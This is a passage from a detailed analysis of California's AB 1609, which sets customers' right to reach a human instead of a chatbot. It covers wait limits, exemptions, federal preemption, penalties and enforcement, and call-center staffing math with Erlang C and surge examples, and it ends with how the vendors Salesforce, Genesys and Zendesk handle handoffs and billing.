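| 10:18 to 10:30 | The agent puts her on hold to call the warehouse | 12 minutes |
| 10:33 to 10:49 | She waits for a supervisor | 16 minutes |

The retailer connected the customer to a person in time, and the first hold was short enough. The wait for the supervisor was a minute over the 15-minute limit, which breaks the law only if the retailer failed to make a good faith effort. If the first agent had come back at 10:45 to apologize and then put her on hold again, that wait would have been split into two holds, each within the limit.

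She waited 42 minutes after asking for an agent, including 28 after one answered, so the retailer stayed within the hour whether the wait is counted from the request or from the connection. The starting point would matter on a longer call. If the agent had answered after 14 minutes and then put her on hold four times for 14 minutes each, she would have waited 70 minutes from the request but 56 from the connection.

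If a customer emails a retailer at 9 a.m. on a Monday to ask for a call from a person, the 15-minute limit doesn't apply, because it excludes email, web contact forms and voicemail. The retailer still seems to have a duty to try to give her an appointment within one business day, by Tuesday, because the exclusion mentions only the 15 minutes. But the retailer could argue that the appointment is an alternative to the 15-minute connection, and so isn't required when the connection isn't. If she then asks in the retailer's chat window at 9:05, the limit does apply, and the retailer has until 9:20 to connect her unless it gives her an appointment.

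A company might try to turn fast requests into slow ones by having its chatbot answer the word "agent" with a link to a contact form, then claiming that the customer made her request through the form. That claim looks weak if the chatbot recognized what she typed, because she had already asked in the chat. It is stronger if the link is the only way to ask, but the company would then have to convince a court that a link to a form is a "simple" way to request a connection.

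### What the agent doesn't have to do

The agent must provide customer service or support directly, but doesn't need the power to solve the problem. A receptionist who takes down the customer's name and promises that a colleague will call probably isn't providing direct service.

A customer whose agent can't approve what she needs, such as a replacement sofa, can ask for a supervisor, but the law doesn't entitle her to be transferred to one. If the company does put her in an escalation queue, the law limits how long she should wait. Spain's law, by contrast, lets customers demand a supervisor.

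The agent can be anywhere in the world, and a company with only daytime agents doesn't have to add a night shift. If a bank's agents finish at 6 p.m., a customer whose card stops working at 11 p.m. may have only the chatbot until morning.

The law does not require the human agent to speak the customer's language. According to the analysis that Assembly members received before their final vote, which CalMatters reproduces, chatbots can be less effective in some languages, and only 29% of businesses had successfully deployed multilingual ones. A Californian who asks for a person because the chatbot can't understand her Vietnamese may still be connected within 15 minutes to someone who speaks only English.

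The law does not specify how much of the conversation the agent must handle personally. An agent who reads, corrects and sends a reply drafted by an AI system is still providing the service. It is much less clear that a customer has reached a person if one worker is nominally in charge of 20 chats and software writes and sends every reply.

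## Which companies are covered and how the law is enforced

AB 1609 applies to any "large private business", meaning one that sells goods and services to customers and takes in more than $500 million a year nationwide. The law is not yet in force, and no court has interpreted it.

### Revenue, with or without a chatbot

The threshold is based on a company's revenue across the United States, not just in California. A furniture chain with $600 million in U.S. sales and a single store in Fresno has to comply. A Swedish chain with $5 billion in worldwide sales but $300 million in the United States probably doesn't. The law doesn't specify which year's revenue counts.

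AB 1609 also doesn't specify whether companies under common ownership count as one. If a holding company owns three retailers with $200 million in revenue each, the group is over the threshold but none of the retailers is. Spain's law avoids this problem by counting the whole group. Franchises raise a similar problem. A traveler who calls a hotel chain's central reservation line is probably dealing with a large private business, but one who calls the hotel itself may reach a franchisee, a separate and much smaller company that uses the chain's name.

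Read literally, "goods and services" covers only companies that provide both, which would leave out most banks, airlines and insurers. A court is unlikely to accept this reading, because it would have given legislators little reason to exempt consumer reporting agencies, which sell services but not goods. The word "private" doesn't exclude companies whose shares trade publicly, since the definition depends only on revenue and customers. Government bodies are not businesses in the ordinary sense, so the law probably doesn't cover the Department of Motor Vehicles or city-owned utilities. It is less clear whether it covers large nonprofits. The June 10 version of the bill exempted nonprofit hospitals, which suggests that Zbur thought it would otherwise have covered them.

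The law can apply to a company that has no chatbot. *California Gives Customers the Right to a Human Agent* (Faisal, 2026) lists having a chatbot as a condition, but Zbur had removed that condition in April. CalChamber complained about the removal in its June letter and guessed that it was a drafting error. Zbur amended the bill three more times without restoring the condition, so the removal was probably deliberate.

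### Customers without an account

The law gives rights to a "customer", meaning a natural person living in California, with residence based on the person's account address. Where the person calls from doesn't matter, so a Californian calling from Texas is still covered. CalChamber had asked for a test of this kind so that companies wouldn't have to work out where each caller was.

The test doesn't work for people who have no account. Someone who buys the sofa as a guest has given the retailer a delivery address but may have no account, and someone who is only thinking of buying one has given it nothing. The retailer could argue that neither is a customer, but the law defines an agent as someone whose service extends to "prospective and existing customers", so its drafters evidently thought that a person could be a customer before buying anything. CalChamber asked Zbur to remove the reference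 to prospective customers, and he kept it. The better reading is probably that the account address determines whether people with an account live in California, and that anyone else can show it in some other way.

### Apps with a free tier

The law covers only services that a customer has paid for or will pay for. It excludes "services or parts of services that offer a free option" to people who could pay later.

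Suppose a music app offers a free version with ads and an ad-free version for $11 a month. A listener who never pays has no right to human customer service. The subscriber's position is less clear. The company could argue that the law excludes the whole app because it has a free option. But under that reading, the words "parts of services" would have little effect, and any subscription business could easily avoid the requirement by adding a token free version. The definition also expressly includes services that customers pay for by subscription. A court would therefore more likely exclude only the free part and let the subscriber ask for a person.

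A listener on a free trial is harder to classify. If the trial turns into a paid subscription unless she cancels, she arguably "will provide" payment, but for now she is using a free option.

Banks might make the same argument about free checking accounts. The customer pays no monthly fee and could usually upgrade to an account that has one, although the bank earns money by lending out her deposit. If the bank has ever charged her for an overdraft, she has a good argument that she paid for the service, because the definition counts fees as payment. The exclusion doesn't affect the customer with the missing sofa, because it applies to services and not to goods.

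### Which utilities are exempt

The law leaves out hospitals and credit reporting agencies, as the writer and activist Cory Doctorow says in *Californians have the legal right to bypass customer service chatbots* (2026). His claim that it also leaves out phone companies, internet providers (including cable companies) and utilities is much too broad. Doctorow calls all five groups "the worst offenders".

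| Service | Exempt from AB 1609? |
|---|---|
| Traditional telephone service | Yes, while it complies with General Order 133 |
| Internet telephony at a fixed address | Yes, on the same condition |
| Mobile phone service | Probably not |
| Home internet and cable television | Probably not |
| Water from a private utility | Yes, while it complies with General Order 103-A |
| Electricity and gas from a private utility | No |
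| Hospital care and billing | Yes |
| Credit reports | Yes |

The utility exemption applies to particular services rather than whole companies. It covers only services that a company provides "subject to, and in compliance with" one of two orders from the state utility regulator, the CPUC. General Order 133 governs telephone service and General Order 103-A governs water. Neither covers electricity or gas, so Pacific Gas and Electric and Southern California Edison, whose revenues are far above the threshold, have to comply with AB 1609. The Assembly Appropriations Committee described the exemption more accurately than Doctorow did, as one for "certain utilities".

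A cable company that sells telephone, television and internet service may be exempt only for its telephone service. If a customer calls about all three on one bill, the company's safest course is to follow AB 1609 for the whole call. CalBroadband, which represents the state's cable companies, was still on the Senate Judiciary Committee's list of opponents in late June, when the bill already exempted telephone service. This suggests that its members did not think they were exempt.

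Mobile companies have a somewhat better argument for the exemption than internet providers do. The CPUC's target for answering calls doesn't apply to them, but AB 1609 refers to General Order 133 as a whole, so a mobile company could claim the exemption if any other part of the order applied to its service. This would defeat the exemption's purpose, which is presumably to spare companies from two sets of rules on the same subject.

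To be exempt, a telephone company must comply with General Order 133, which sets standards for repairs as well as for answering calls. Read literally, this means a company that answers promptly but repairs its lines too slowly loses the exemption. The company must also be following its corrective action plan, "if any", but a company normally has such a plan only because it has missed a standard. Legislators probably intended to let a company keep the exemption if it follows its plan, but the text can also be read to require full compliance with both the order and the plan.

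### Hospitals, credit agencies and business lines

The hospital exemption covers appointments, referrals, billing, insurance and nearly everything else a patient might call about, but it applies only to licensed general, psychiatric and special hospitals. Health insurers, nursing homes, laboratories and separate medical groups must comply with AB 1609 if they are large enough.

Consumer reporting agencies are exempt, whatever the customer is calling about. The law uses the definition in the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, which covers the three big credit bureaus and many companies that screen tenants and job applicants. A bureau that sells credit monitoring subscriptions could claim the exemption for those customers too. Federal law requires the national bureaus to give people who receive their credit file a toll-free number staffed during normal business hours, but it doesn't limit how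 long callers can be kept waiting.

The exemption for business customers depends on the support channel, as the Business Software Alliance complained in August. A software company with one support site for everyone can either set up a separate line for business customers, which the alliance considers wasteful, or treat everyone as a consumer. The company could also argue that its customer is the user's employer, but that argument is weaker when the user is a freelancer with an account in her own name.

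### Emergencies and outages

A company doesn't break the law if an emergency or unforeseen circumstances beyond its reasonable control prevent it from complying. The law's examples of emergencies include "information technology or telecommunications outages" and power shutoffs that utilities order to prevent wildfires. Unlike the good faith standard, these excuses apply to every duty, including the duty to disclose a chatbot.

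CalChamber had asked Zbur to list outages as examples of unforeseen circumstances beyond a company's control. The final text lists them under emergencies, without requiring that they be unforeseen or beyond the company's control. A retailer whose careless software update crashes its phone system could therefore claim the excuse. A prosecutor would argue that an ordinary crash is not an "extraordinary or emergency" situation.

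Either way, the emergency must have prevented the company from complying. A wildfire in Los Angeles doesn't excuse a bank whose agents all work in Ohio, unless the fire makes far more customers call. Doctorow complains that companies always claim to be "experiencing an unusually high call volume." A company that plays such a recording every day would struggle to prove that the volume was unforeseen.

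### Airlines, national banks and federal law

Some companies may argue that they are exempt because federal law preempts, or overrides, the state law. Airlines have the most obvious argument. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 bars states from enforcing laws related to an airline's prices, routes or services, and an airline would argue that answering passengers' questions is a service.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, reads "service" narrowly. In *Charas v. Trans World Airlines* (1998), it held that the word refers to matters such as flight schedules and destinations, not to drinks or help with luggage. It applied the same reading in *National Federation of the Blind v. United Airlines* (2016), holding that airport check-in kiosks weren't a service. United still won, because detailed federal rules on passengers with disabilities barred the state-law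 claims. Courts elsewhere have read "service" more broadly.

An airline could similarly argue that federal law overrides AB 1609, since a 2024 federal law requires airlines to offer live agents around the clock by phone, chat or text. But that law has no 15-minute limit, and an airline can obey both. Under the Ninth Circuit's reading of federal law, AB 1609 probably applies to airlines, though California's courts don't have to follow that reading and the US Supreme Court could reject it.

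National banks would have a harder time arguing that federal law overrides AB 1609. Federal law displaces a state consumer finance law that prevents or significantly interferes with a national bank's use of its powers. In *Cantero v. Bank of America* (2024), the Supreme Court told lower courts to judge interference by comparing the state law with those in its earlier cases, but it set no clear line. AB 1609 would raise banks' staffing costs but doesn't restrict the loans they make, the accounts they offer or the interest they charge. A bank might have a stronger argument against the duty to disclose chatbots, because federal banking regulations list disclosure requirements among the state rules that don't apply to its deposit accounts.

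Congress has not passed a general law overriding state AI laws. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that heads of leading AI companies met President Trump in late September to endorse self-regulation, but a policy of self-regulation can't repeal a state statute. Even if Congress barred states from regulating AI, most of AB 1609 might survive. The duty to disclose chatbots would be at risk, but the limits on waiting also apply to companies that use keypress menus without AI.

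### What a company must show for good faith

The good faith defense covers only the two duties with time limits. A company meets those duties by using "commercially reasonable and practicable" standards that it designed and intended for compliance. The Senate Judiciary Committee concluded that such a company is "insulated from liability", even if some customers wait too long.

Suppose two retailers each get 900 requests for a person on a Monday but have enough agents for only 400. The first had forecast 400 requests based on past Mondays, but a warehouse failure delayed thousands of deliveries. The second gets 900 requests every Monday. Their customers wait equally long, but only the first retailer can plausibly say that it designed its staffing to meet the limits.

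CalChamber wanted Zbur to delete "designed and intended", because the phrase would require a court to examine the company's motives as well as its standards. Zbur kept it, so a company using this defense has to show that it was aiming at the time limits in the law. It can't call an hour-long queue commercially reasonable just because such queues are normal in its industry. The law also requires the company to use the standards, so a written policy that managers ignore is not enough.

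The phrase "commercially reasonable" still leaves room for argument about cost. A company could show that answering every call within 15 minutes on its busiest day would require 50 more agents, who would sit idle for the rest of the month. This defense is weaker than it would be if the law required a connection in every case, because the company can instead offer an appointment for the next business day, which costs much less.

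The Attorney General lost the power to write regulations under the law in June, so no agency will settle these questions in advance. GovBuddy's summary of the law still lists that power. The law also doesn't specify whether the company must prove its good faith or the prosecutor must prove the lack of it. In Spain, the company has to prove that it complied.

### One violation or five hundred

A company that breaks the law owes a civil penalty of up to $5,000 for the first violation and up to $10,000 for each later one. PYMNTS mentions only the $5,000 figure. It is hard to tell from these figures how much a company could owe in total, because the law doesn't specify what counts as a violation.

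Suppose 10,000 Californians ask to speak to a person at a retailer in one month. The retailer has too few agents and makes no good faith effort to meet 500 of these requests, spread over 20 days. The table shows the maximum penalty under each way of counting violations, and the average cost to the retailer if it has a one-in-ten chance of having to pay.

| What counts as a violation | Violations | Maximum penalty | Average cost at a one-in-ten chance |
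|---|---|---|---|
| The month's understaffing as a whole | 1 | $5,000 | $500 |
| Each day | 20 | $195,000 | $19,500 |
| Each customer | 500 | $4,995,000 | $499,500 |

If the retailer could have met the limits by hiring ten more agents at $5,000 a month each, it saved $50,000 by not hiring them. The average penalty is larger than that saving only if violations are counted by customer. Under either of the other counts, a company that cared only about money would break the law and risk the penalty.

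In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), a case about door-to-door encyclopedia sellers, the California Supreme Court interpreted a similar penalty for false advertising and held that the number of violations depended on how many people the sellers had misled, not on how many false statements they had made. Later courts have decided how to count violations based on the facts of each case. *Jayhill* fits a chatbot that claims to be human quite well, because that also deceives individual customers. It fits the time limits less neatly, since a company may break those through a single staffing decision.

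CalChamber's June letter asked for penalties only for repeated or willful violations, and for a rule against counting violations by customer, interaction or call. It also asked for a $2,500 limit on the first penalty and a chance to fix the problem before paying it. The legislature adopted none of this. A prosecutor can therefore argue that legislators knew a court might count violations by customer and left that possible, while the company can argue that they never decided how violations should be counted.

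A company could also argue that the $10,000 maximum applies only after a court has found a first violation. In the example, that would reduce the maximum penalty, counting violations by customer, to $2.5 million. A judge can set a penalty far below any of these maximums.

### Whether customers can sue anyway

AB 1609 "does not establish a private right of action", so customers can't sue under it. But they can sue under the Unfair Competition Law, California's general ban on unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to WilmerHale, the only AI or privacy bill in California's 2026 session that created a new right to sue was one on children and companion chatbots.

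Under the "unlawful" part of the ban, a business practice that breaks another law also breaks the Unfair Competition Law, even if the other law gives customers no right to sue. The leading case is *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013). Customers accused the bank of raising fees without the disclosures that the federal Truth in Savings Act requires. Congress had repealed the part of that act that let customers sue, and the bank argued that customers shouldn't be able to get around the repeal. The California Supreme Court held that they could sue under the Unfair Competition Law, because Congress had removed one remedy without prohibiting the use of state law.

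A court would probably treat AB 1609 in the same way, because the law only declines to create a right to sue. The California Consumer Privacy Act, the state's main privacy law, expressly blocks borrowing by providing that nothing in it may serve as the basis for a private right of action under any other law. AB 1609 has no such provision, and its last section makes its remedies cumulative with those of other laws. A company would point to the Senate Judiciary Committee's statement that the bill was "enforceable by public prosecutors only". That statement is evidence of what legislators expected, but *Rose* suggests that a court would want a clearer prohibition.

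The larger obstacle is that a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the violation. Voters added this requirement in 2004 to stop lawyers from suing on behalf of people who had suffered no harm. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), the California Supreme Court held that even a small economic loss is enough. Time spent waiting for customer service probably doesn't count as an economic loss.

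The customer with the missing sofa lost the price of the sofa because the retailer didn't deliver it, so she has a good claim for breach of contract but a poor one about the wait to reach a person. Someone who tries to cancel a $40 subscription the day before it renews has a stronger claim about the wait, because she loses $40 if the company keeps her waiting until the renewal goes through. It would help if she could show that an agent would have cancelled in time, but the company would reply that it could have given her an appointment for the next business day anyway.

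Even if she wins, she can recover only the $40 and perhaps get a court order against the practice, because the Unfair Competition Law doesn't provide damages to private plaintiffs. Almost nobody would sue over just $40. A class action could combine thousands of such claims, but many large companies' terms of service require customers to arbitrate disputes individually. So because AB 1609 doesn't address borrowing, companies have a reason to be careful, especially with cancellations and refunds, but most customers still have no practical remedy.

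Prosecutors can add a claim under the Unfair Competition Law to one under AB 1609 without showing that anyone lost money. AB 1609 provides only penalties, but the added claim lets them seek refunds for customers and an order to change the practice, as well as a further penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation. They have four years to bring that claim, while the limit for AB 1609's own penalties is probably one year. The Unfair Competition Law may therefore be the more useful of the two.

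### Who will enforce it, and with what evidence

Doctorow's main objection to the law's enforcement is that companies able to "mollify or intimidate the public prosecutor" will escape punishment. He already distrusts Attorney General Rob Bonta for letting Paramount and Warner merge.

A company would have to win over more than one office. The law doesn't define "public prosecutor", but the March version named the Attorney General and district attorneys, and the term normally includes city attorneys too. California's 58 district attorneys are all elected, and enforcing this law would be popular. Zbur told Ars Technica, in remarks Doctorow quotes, that it was probably the most popular of his recent bills. Money is a bigger obstacle to enforcement than intimidation. A local office with a few consumer lawyers has little reason to fight a company with billions in revenue if the court might count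 a month of long waits as one $5,000 violation.

Doctorow also points out that customers may get into legal trouble if they record their calls as evidence. California bans recording a confidential conversation unless everyone on the line consents. A company recorded without its consent can sue the customer for $5,000, the same amount as the maximum penalty for a company's first violation of AB 1609. Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026) notes that another law from the same session, SB 690, restricts some private suits over online tracking but does not change those over wiretapping and eavesdropping.

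A customer rarely needs a recording to prove a long wait, so she can usually avoid the legal risk of recording secretly. Her phone's call log shows when a call began and how long it lasted, and a screenshot of a chat shows when she asked for a person. The log doesn't show when in the call she asked for an agent, so it helps to note the time. If she does want to record, she can tell the agent, who arguably consents by continuing to talk. The company's announcement that it may record the call probably helps her too, because neither side can then expect the conversation to stay private. That argument is unreliable if either side is using a mobile phone, because a separate section of the recording law protects those calls whether or not they are confidential.

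Prosecutors can do much more because the recording ban exempts the Attorney General, district attorneys and their investigators. They could open accounts with a California address, call a company 200 times and record how long each wait lasted. This would be cheap, and it would work well against a company that hides its chatbot or offers no way to ask for a person, because good faith is no defense to either violation.

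Test calls aren't enough to prove a violation for late connections, because a prosecutor also needs the company's forecasts, staffing plans and call records. The Attorney General can usually subpoena these before filing a lawsuit, but not from national banks. In *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009), the US Supreme Court held that a state attorney general may sue a national bank to enforce state law, but can't subpoena its records beforehand. AB 1609 doesn't require any company to keep such records, so a subpoena may not produce much.

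## Preparing for January 2027: staff, queues and software

A company with enough agents to answer all its calls will answer nearly all of them within 15 minutes on an ordinary day. The limit gets hard to meet when demand jumps, which is when the appointment option matters most. Companies also need software that detects when a customer asks for a person, because the 15 minutes start with that request.

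### How many agents 15 minutes takes

Call centers commonly plan their staffing with the Erlang C formula, named after the Danish mathematician Agner Krarup Erlang. It gives the chance that a customer will wait longer than some chosen time. The inputs are:

- *r*, the number of requests per hour
- *h*, the average handling time, meaning the mean time an agent spends on one contact, including the work that follows it
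- *N*, the number of agents on shift
- *t*, the waiting time of interest

Multiplying *r* by *h* gives the load, *a*, the average number of agents busy at once. If 200 customers an hour ask for a person and each takes six minutes, they create 1,200 minutes of work every hour, enough to keep 20 agents busy, so *a* is 20.

The chance that a customer has to wait at all is *C* = *X* / (*S* + *X*), where

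*X* = (*a*ᴺ / *N*!) × *N* / (*N* − *a*)

*S* = 1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*ᴺ⁻¹/(*N* − 1)!

The chance of waiting longer than *t* is then *C* × exp(−(*N* − *a*) × *t* / *h*), with *t* and *h* in the same units.

With 22 agents, *C* is 0.57. For a wait of 15 minutes, the exponent is −(22 − 20) × 15/6 = −5, and exp(−5) is 0.0067. Multiplying this by *C* gives 0.0038, so about one customer in 260 waits more than 15 minutes.

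The formula assumes that requests arrive at random but at a steady average rate, that any agent can take any request, and that agents answer in order of arrival. It also assumes that handling times vary in a particular way (many short, a few very long) and that nobody hangs up. It works only if *N* is greater than *a*. Twenty agents can't keep up with 20 agents' work, because they can't make up the time they spend idle when the queue is empty.

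| Agents | Share of time busy | Average wait | Answered within 20 seconds | Wait over 5 minutes | Wait over 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 95% | 4.6 minutes | 28% | 33% | 6% |
| 22 | 91% | 1.7 minutes | 49% | 11% | 0.4% |
| 23 | 87% | 50 seconds | 65% | 3% | 0.02% |
| 24 | 83% | 27 seconds | 76% | 1% | Almost none |
| 25 | 80% | 15 seconds | 84% | 0.3% | Almost none |

A common industry target, answering 80% of calls within 20 seconds, takes 25 agents here. Spain's limit of three minutes for 95% of requests takes 24. The March version of AB 1609 set a five-minute limit, and keeping the share of longer waits below 5% takes 23. The 15-minute limit in the final law takes 22, or 21 if the company accepts missing it for 12 customers an hour. The company needs at least 21 agents to keep up with calls at all, so the final limit requires little more than the minimum staff.

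### Where long waits come from

Hour-long waits can persist, even though 15 minutes is easy to achieve, mostly because some customers hang up, contrary to the earlier assumption. Suppose 200 customers call each hour and the company has only 18 agents, who can serve 180. The queue grows until the wait is long enough to make the other 20 give up, and the company can run like this for years. A wait that is long every day therefore suggests that a company has too few agents to answer everyone and is relying on some customers to give up.

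Companies rarely publish their waiting times, so it's hard to know how many are in this position. The best clue is the survey by Kagan and colleagues, in which 24 to 33% of people who had dealt with a person had waited less than a minute. In the example, 59% would wait less than a minute with 22 agents and 36% with 21. The typical respondent seems to have faced a queue at least as slow as the one with 21 agents, where 6% wait more than 15 minutes. The comparison is rough because respondents were recalling contacts with many companies, some much smaller than the one in the example.

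Some waits are deliberate rather than caused by short staffing. Mitchell (2026) recounts in *California Lawmaker Proposes 5-Minute Human Customer Support Rule for Big Businesses* that in 2025 the computer maker HP made callers wait 15 minutes, hoping they would look for help online instead. HP dropped the policy after its agents complained about having to face the angry callers. AB 1609 wouldn't clearly forbid a deliberate 14-minute wait, and HP's experience suggests that customers who get only what the law promises will be unhappy.

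### A busy afternoon

Trade groups' best argument against the time limits was that demand comes in surges. The Erlang C formula doesn't apply when requests arrive faster than agents can serve them, but the wait can be calculated directly. Suppose the company has 22 agents, who can serve 220 customers an hour, and requests rise from 200 to 240 an hour at 10 a.m. The queue then grows by 20 people an hour. The agents need 15 minutes to serve 55 people, so a new arrival's wait passes 15 minutes when the queue reaches 55, two and three-quarter hours after the surge begins.

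If the surge lasts four hours, 80 people are waiting at the end, and the last to join will wait nearly 22 minutes. Recovery is slow too. With requests back at 200 an hour, the queue shrinks by only 20 an hour and takes another four hours to clear. In all, about 550 customers arrive when the wait is over 15 minutes, because of a surge of only 20%. (In practice some would hang up, which shortens the queue for the rest.)

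But preventing this surge would take only one extra agent for the four hours. That agent would serve 40 more people, and nobody would wait much more than ten minutes.

If requests surge to 400 an hour, the wait passes 15 minutes just 18 minutes after the surge begins, before a manager could call anyone in. Keeping the queue at 40 people or fewer would take 17 more agents for four hours, and they would have nothing to do on most other days. For surges of this size, the objection would be fair if the law offered no alternative to the 15-minute limit.

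### What appointments can and can't do

Alternatively, the company can let the queue grow to 40 people, a wait of about 11 minutes, and give appointments to anyone who contacts it while the queue is full. That means 40 appointments in the smaller surge and 680 in the larger one.

| | Smaller surge | Larger surge |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per hour, for four hours | 240 | 400 |
| Time until the wait passes 15 minutes | 2 hours 45 minutes | 18 minutes |
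| Extra agents to keep the queue to 40 people | 1 for four hours | 17 for four hours |
| Appointments needed instead | 40 | 680 |
| Agents' time those appointments take | 4 hours | 68 hours |

Appointments give the company time to prepare and let it spread calls out, but they don't reduce the amount of work. Forty six-minute appointments still take one agent four hours. The company could handle the 680 appointments with eight or nine extra agents over the next eight working hours, instead of finding 17 at once.

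The company still has to set aside agents for the appointments each day, or it will only move that day's queue to the next morning. If it schedules the 40 appointments over four hours the next morning, when 200 people an hour are also calling, the work rises from enough to occupy 20 of its 22 agents to enough to occupy 21, and the share of callers waiting more than 15 minutes rises from 0.4% to about 6%. The company then needs to bring in one more agent or move the appointments to a quieter hour. If only 120 people call between 8 and 9 a.m. and all 22 agents are on shift, they can easily handle the 40 appointments as well.

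A large call center can easily keep appointments on time. With 22 agents on six-minute conversations, one becomes free about every 16 seconds, so the software can give a 2:15 appointment to whoever finishes next.

Small specialist teams have a harder time. The state's manufacturers had complained that some questions need an engineer. Suppose four customers an hour each need an engineer for half an hour. That is enough work to keep two engineers constantly busy, but the company would need six, each busy a third of the time, to keep the share of customers waiting more than 15 minutes below 1%. It would do much better to have an ordinary agent answer and book a time with an engineer. Three engineers could probably handle those appointments.

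### Putting Californians first

A national company can also meet the limits at almost no cost by having its software recognize Californians' accounts and move those callers to the front of the queue. AB 1609 protects only people who live in California, about 12% of Americans, so the company can easily meet the limits even during a surge, though other callers wait longer. When 240 people an hour are calling and about 29 of them are Californians, the Californians wait less than 20 seconds on average for the next free agent.

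The law doesn't forbid this. It works less well for people who buy as guests or call from an unfamiliar number, since the software can't tell where they live. It also does nothing for a company whose customers are mostly Californian. Still, it considerably weakens the surge objection. It also means customers in other states may gain nothing from the law, or be worse off because of it.

### Harder conversations

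Chatbots change the calculation because they handle the easy requests. Suppose half of the 200 requests take three minutes each and half take nine, for an average of six. If a chatbot resolves all the three-minute requests, agents have half as many conversations, but the average length rises to nine minutes, so the load falls by only a quarter, from 20 to 15.

| Requests per hour | Average handling time | Load | Agents needed to keep waits over 15 minutes below 1% |
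|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6 minutes | 20 | 22 |
| 100 | 9 minutes | 15 | 18 |
| 200 | 9 minutes | 30 | 33 |

So a company that halves its conversations can cut its agents by less than a fifth. A manager who expected to need 11 agents would give those 11 people enough work to keep 15 busy, and the queue would grow all day. Commonwealth Bank may have made this kind of mistake with its voice bot, though its calls were also rising.

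The last row shows what happens if the number of requests doesn't fall, which could be because the business grows or because customers who used to give up inside the chatbot now reach a person. If each request takes nine minutes, 22 agents can meet the standard for only about 130 requests an hour.

Gartner has forecast that laws like this one could raise demand for human agents by as much as 30% over two years, according to Mitchell. In the original example, that would mean 260 requests an hour and 28 agents instead of 22. Mitchell adds that companies could offset the increase by using AI to help agents work faster, as L'Oréal did, or by fixing the problems that make people call. For example, a retailer would get fewer calls if it stopped recording undelivered sofas as delivered.

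### What the software has to do

The customer with the missing sofa opens the retailer's chat window during a surge. A system set up for the law might record the following:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00:00 a.m. | She types "can someone please just call me" |
| 10:00:01 | The chatbot treats this as a request for a person, and the 15-minute clock starts |
| 10:00:02 | The software estimates a wait of 18 minutes |
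| 10:00:10 | The chatbot gives her an appointment at 2:15 p.m. and attaches the conversation to it |
| 2:15 p.m. | An agent calls her with the conversation and her order on the screen |
| 2:21 p.m. | The agent orders a new sofa and notes the result |

Recognizing the request is the first difficulty. Her message doesn't contain "agent", "human" or "representative", so a keyword chatbot would miss it. A language model would probably catch it, and a button marked "talk to a person" would avoid the problem. Voice systems are more likely to get it wrong because they transcribe speech less accurately in noisy places. An unwanted transfer takes up a few minutes of an agent's time, but if the software misses a real request, the company may have broken one of the duties that good faith doesn't excuse. It therefore makes sense to set the software to transfer the customer whenever the request is unclear.

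Call center software can also mismeasure the wait. It usually starts timing when a customer enters the queue for an agent, but under the law the wait starts when the customer asks for one. If the chatbot spends three minutes on another suggestion after the request and the customer then queues for 14 minutes, the software records 14 minutes instead of 17. The chatbot therefore has to pass the time of the request to the phone system, which may be awkward if they come from different suppliers.

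The software can estimate the wait by dividing the number of people waiting by the number the agents serve in an hour. With 22 agents and 40 people waiting, the wait is about 11 minutes. The company should offer appointments before the estimate reaches 15 minutes, because estimates are sometimes wrong and a few long conversations can stall the queue. It also has to connect the software to the agents' schedule so that the chatbot doesn't book more people for the same time than the agents can serve.

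AB 1609 doesn't require companies to pass the conversation on to the agent, but doing so saves time for both the customer and the agent. If each customer spends one minute repeating herself, a six-minute conversation takes seven minutes, and a load of 20 rises to more than 23. The company would need three or four more agents to handle the extra load.

### What Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys changed

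Most large companies buy this software from suppliers. PYMNTS named three suppliers that are building the handoff into their products, and most of the details come from the suppliers' own announcements. All three released the main features before Newsom signed the law, so they were probably responding more to competition than to California's legislation.

In March 2026, Salesforce launched Agentforce Contact Center, which puts phone calls, chats, customer records and AI into one system. According to Salesforce's *Introducing the Agentic Contact Center* (2026), an agent who takes over from the AI immediately gets the full transcript and the customer's history, so the customer never has to repeat anything. Salesforce also claims that the product can reduce average handling time. This doesn't quite contradict the arithmetic above, because a good handoff shortens each conversation, but Salesforce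 promises in the same announcement that the AI will leave only the most complex or urgent cases to people, which lengthens the average.

In ITPro's *Salesforce targets unified customer support automation with Agentforce Contact Center*, a Salesforce executive said that some of its customers, especially in travel and hospitality, had a containment rate of 40 to 60% for phone calls. The executive described these as calls that the AI handled well, but a containment rate alone can't show that.

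Genesys announced four connected products in early September. They are meant to work out what a customer wants, plan how to get it done and coordinate the AI systems, people and software involved, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Genesys Unveils New AI Orchestration Capabilities, Advances Its Agentic Virtual Agent*. Fisher (2026), in *Genesys Unveils AI Control Plane and Agentic Orchestration Stack at Xperience 2026*, reports that they are also meant to keep customers from repeating themselves as they move between bots and agents. If the products do this, they would help with the handoff and might help a company meet the 15-minute limit. The company using them would still have to set that limit and provide the agents.

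### Who pays when a person finishes the conversation

Zendesk's changes affect billing as well as software. Zendesk wasn't charging for conversations a human finishes even before the changes, so PYMNTS was misleading when it reported in October that Zendesk "no longer" charges for them. Under the older rules in Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents*, a conversation stops counting as a paid resolution as soon as it goes to a human agent. A Zendesk product manager had told customers the same thing by February 2025.

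What Zendesk did on May 18, 2026 was to sort conversations into three tiers:

| Tier | What happened | Charged? |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted escalation | The AI helped, for example by identifying the customer, but a person finished | No |
| Contained resolution | The customer didn't come back for 72 hours, but a language model that read the conversation couldn't confirm that it solved the problem | No |
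| Verified resolution | The customer didn't come back for 72 hours, and the language model confirmed that it did | Yes |

The old and new systems still run side by side. Zendesk gives each company 30 days' notice before moving it to the new system, usually when the company renews its subscription.

Half of the customers retailer B counted as "contained" had given up. Zendesk's tiers should in principle put many of them in the second tier, "contained", instead of "verified", so the retailer could identify them for the first time. But the language model reads only the conversation. If the chatbot wrongly tells a customer that her sofa has arrived and she leaves without arguing, she might look satisfied. The tiers also have no obvious place for customers who ask for a person and leave before reaching one, the group AB 1609 is mainly about, because a conversation counts as "contained" only if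 the customer didn't ask for a person.

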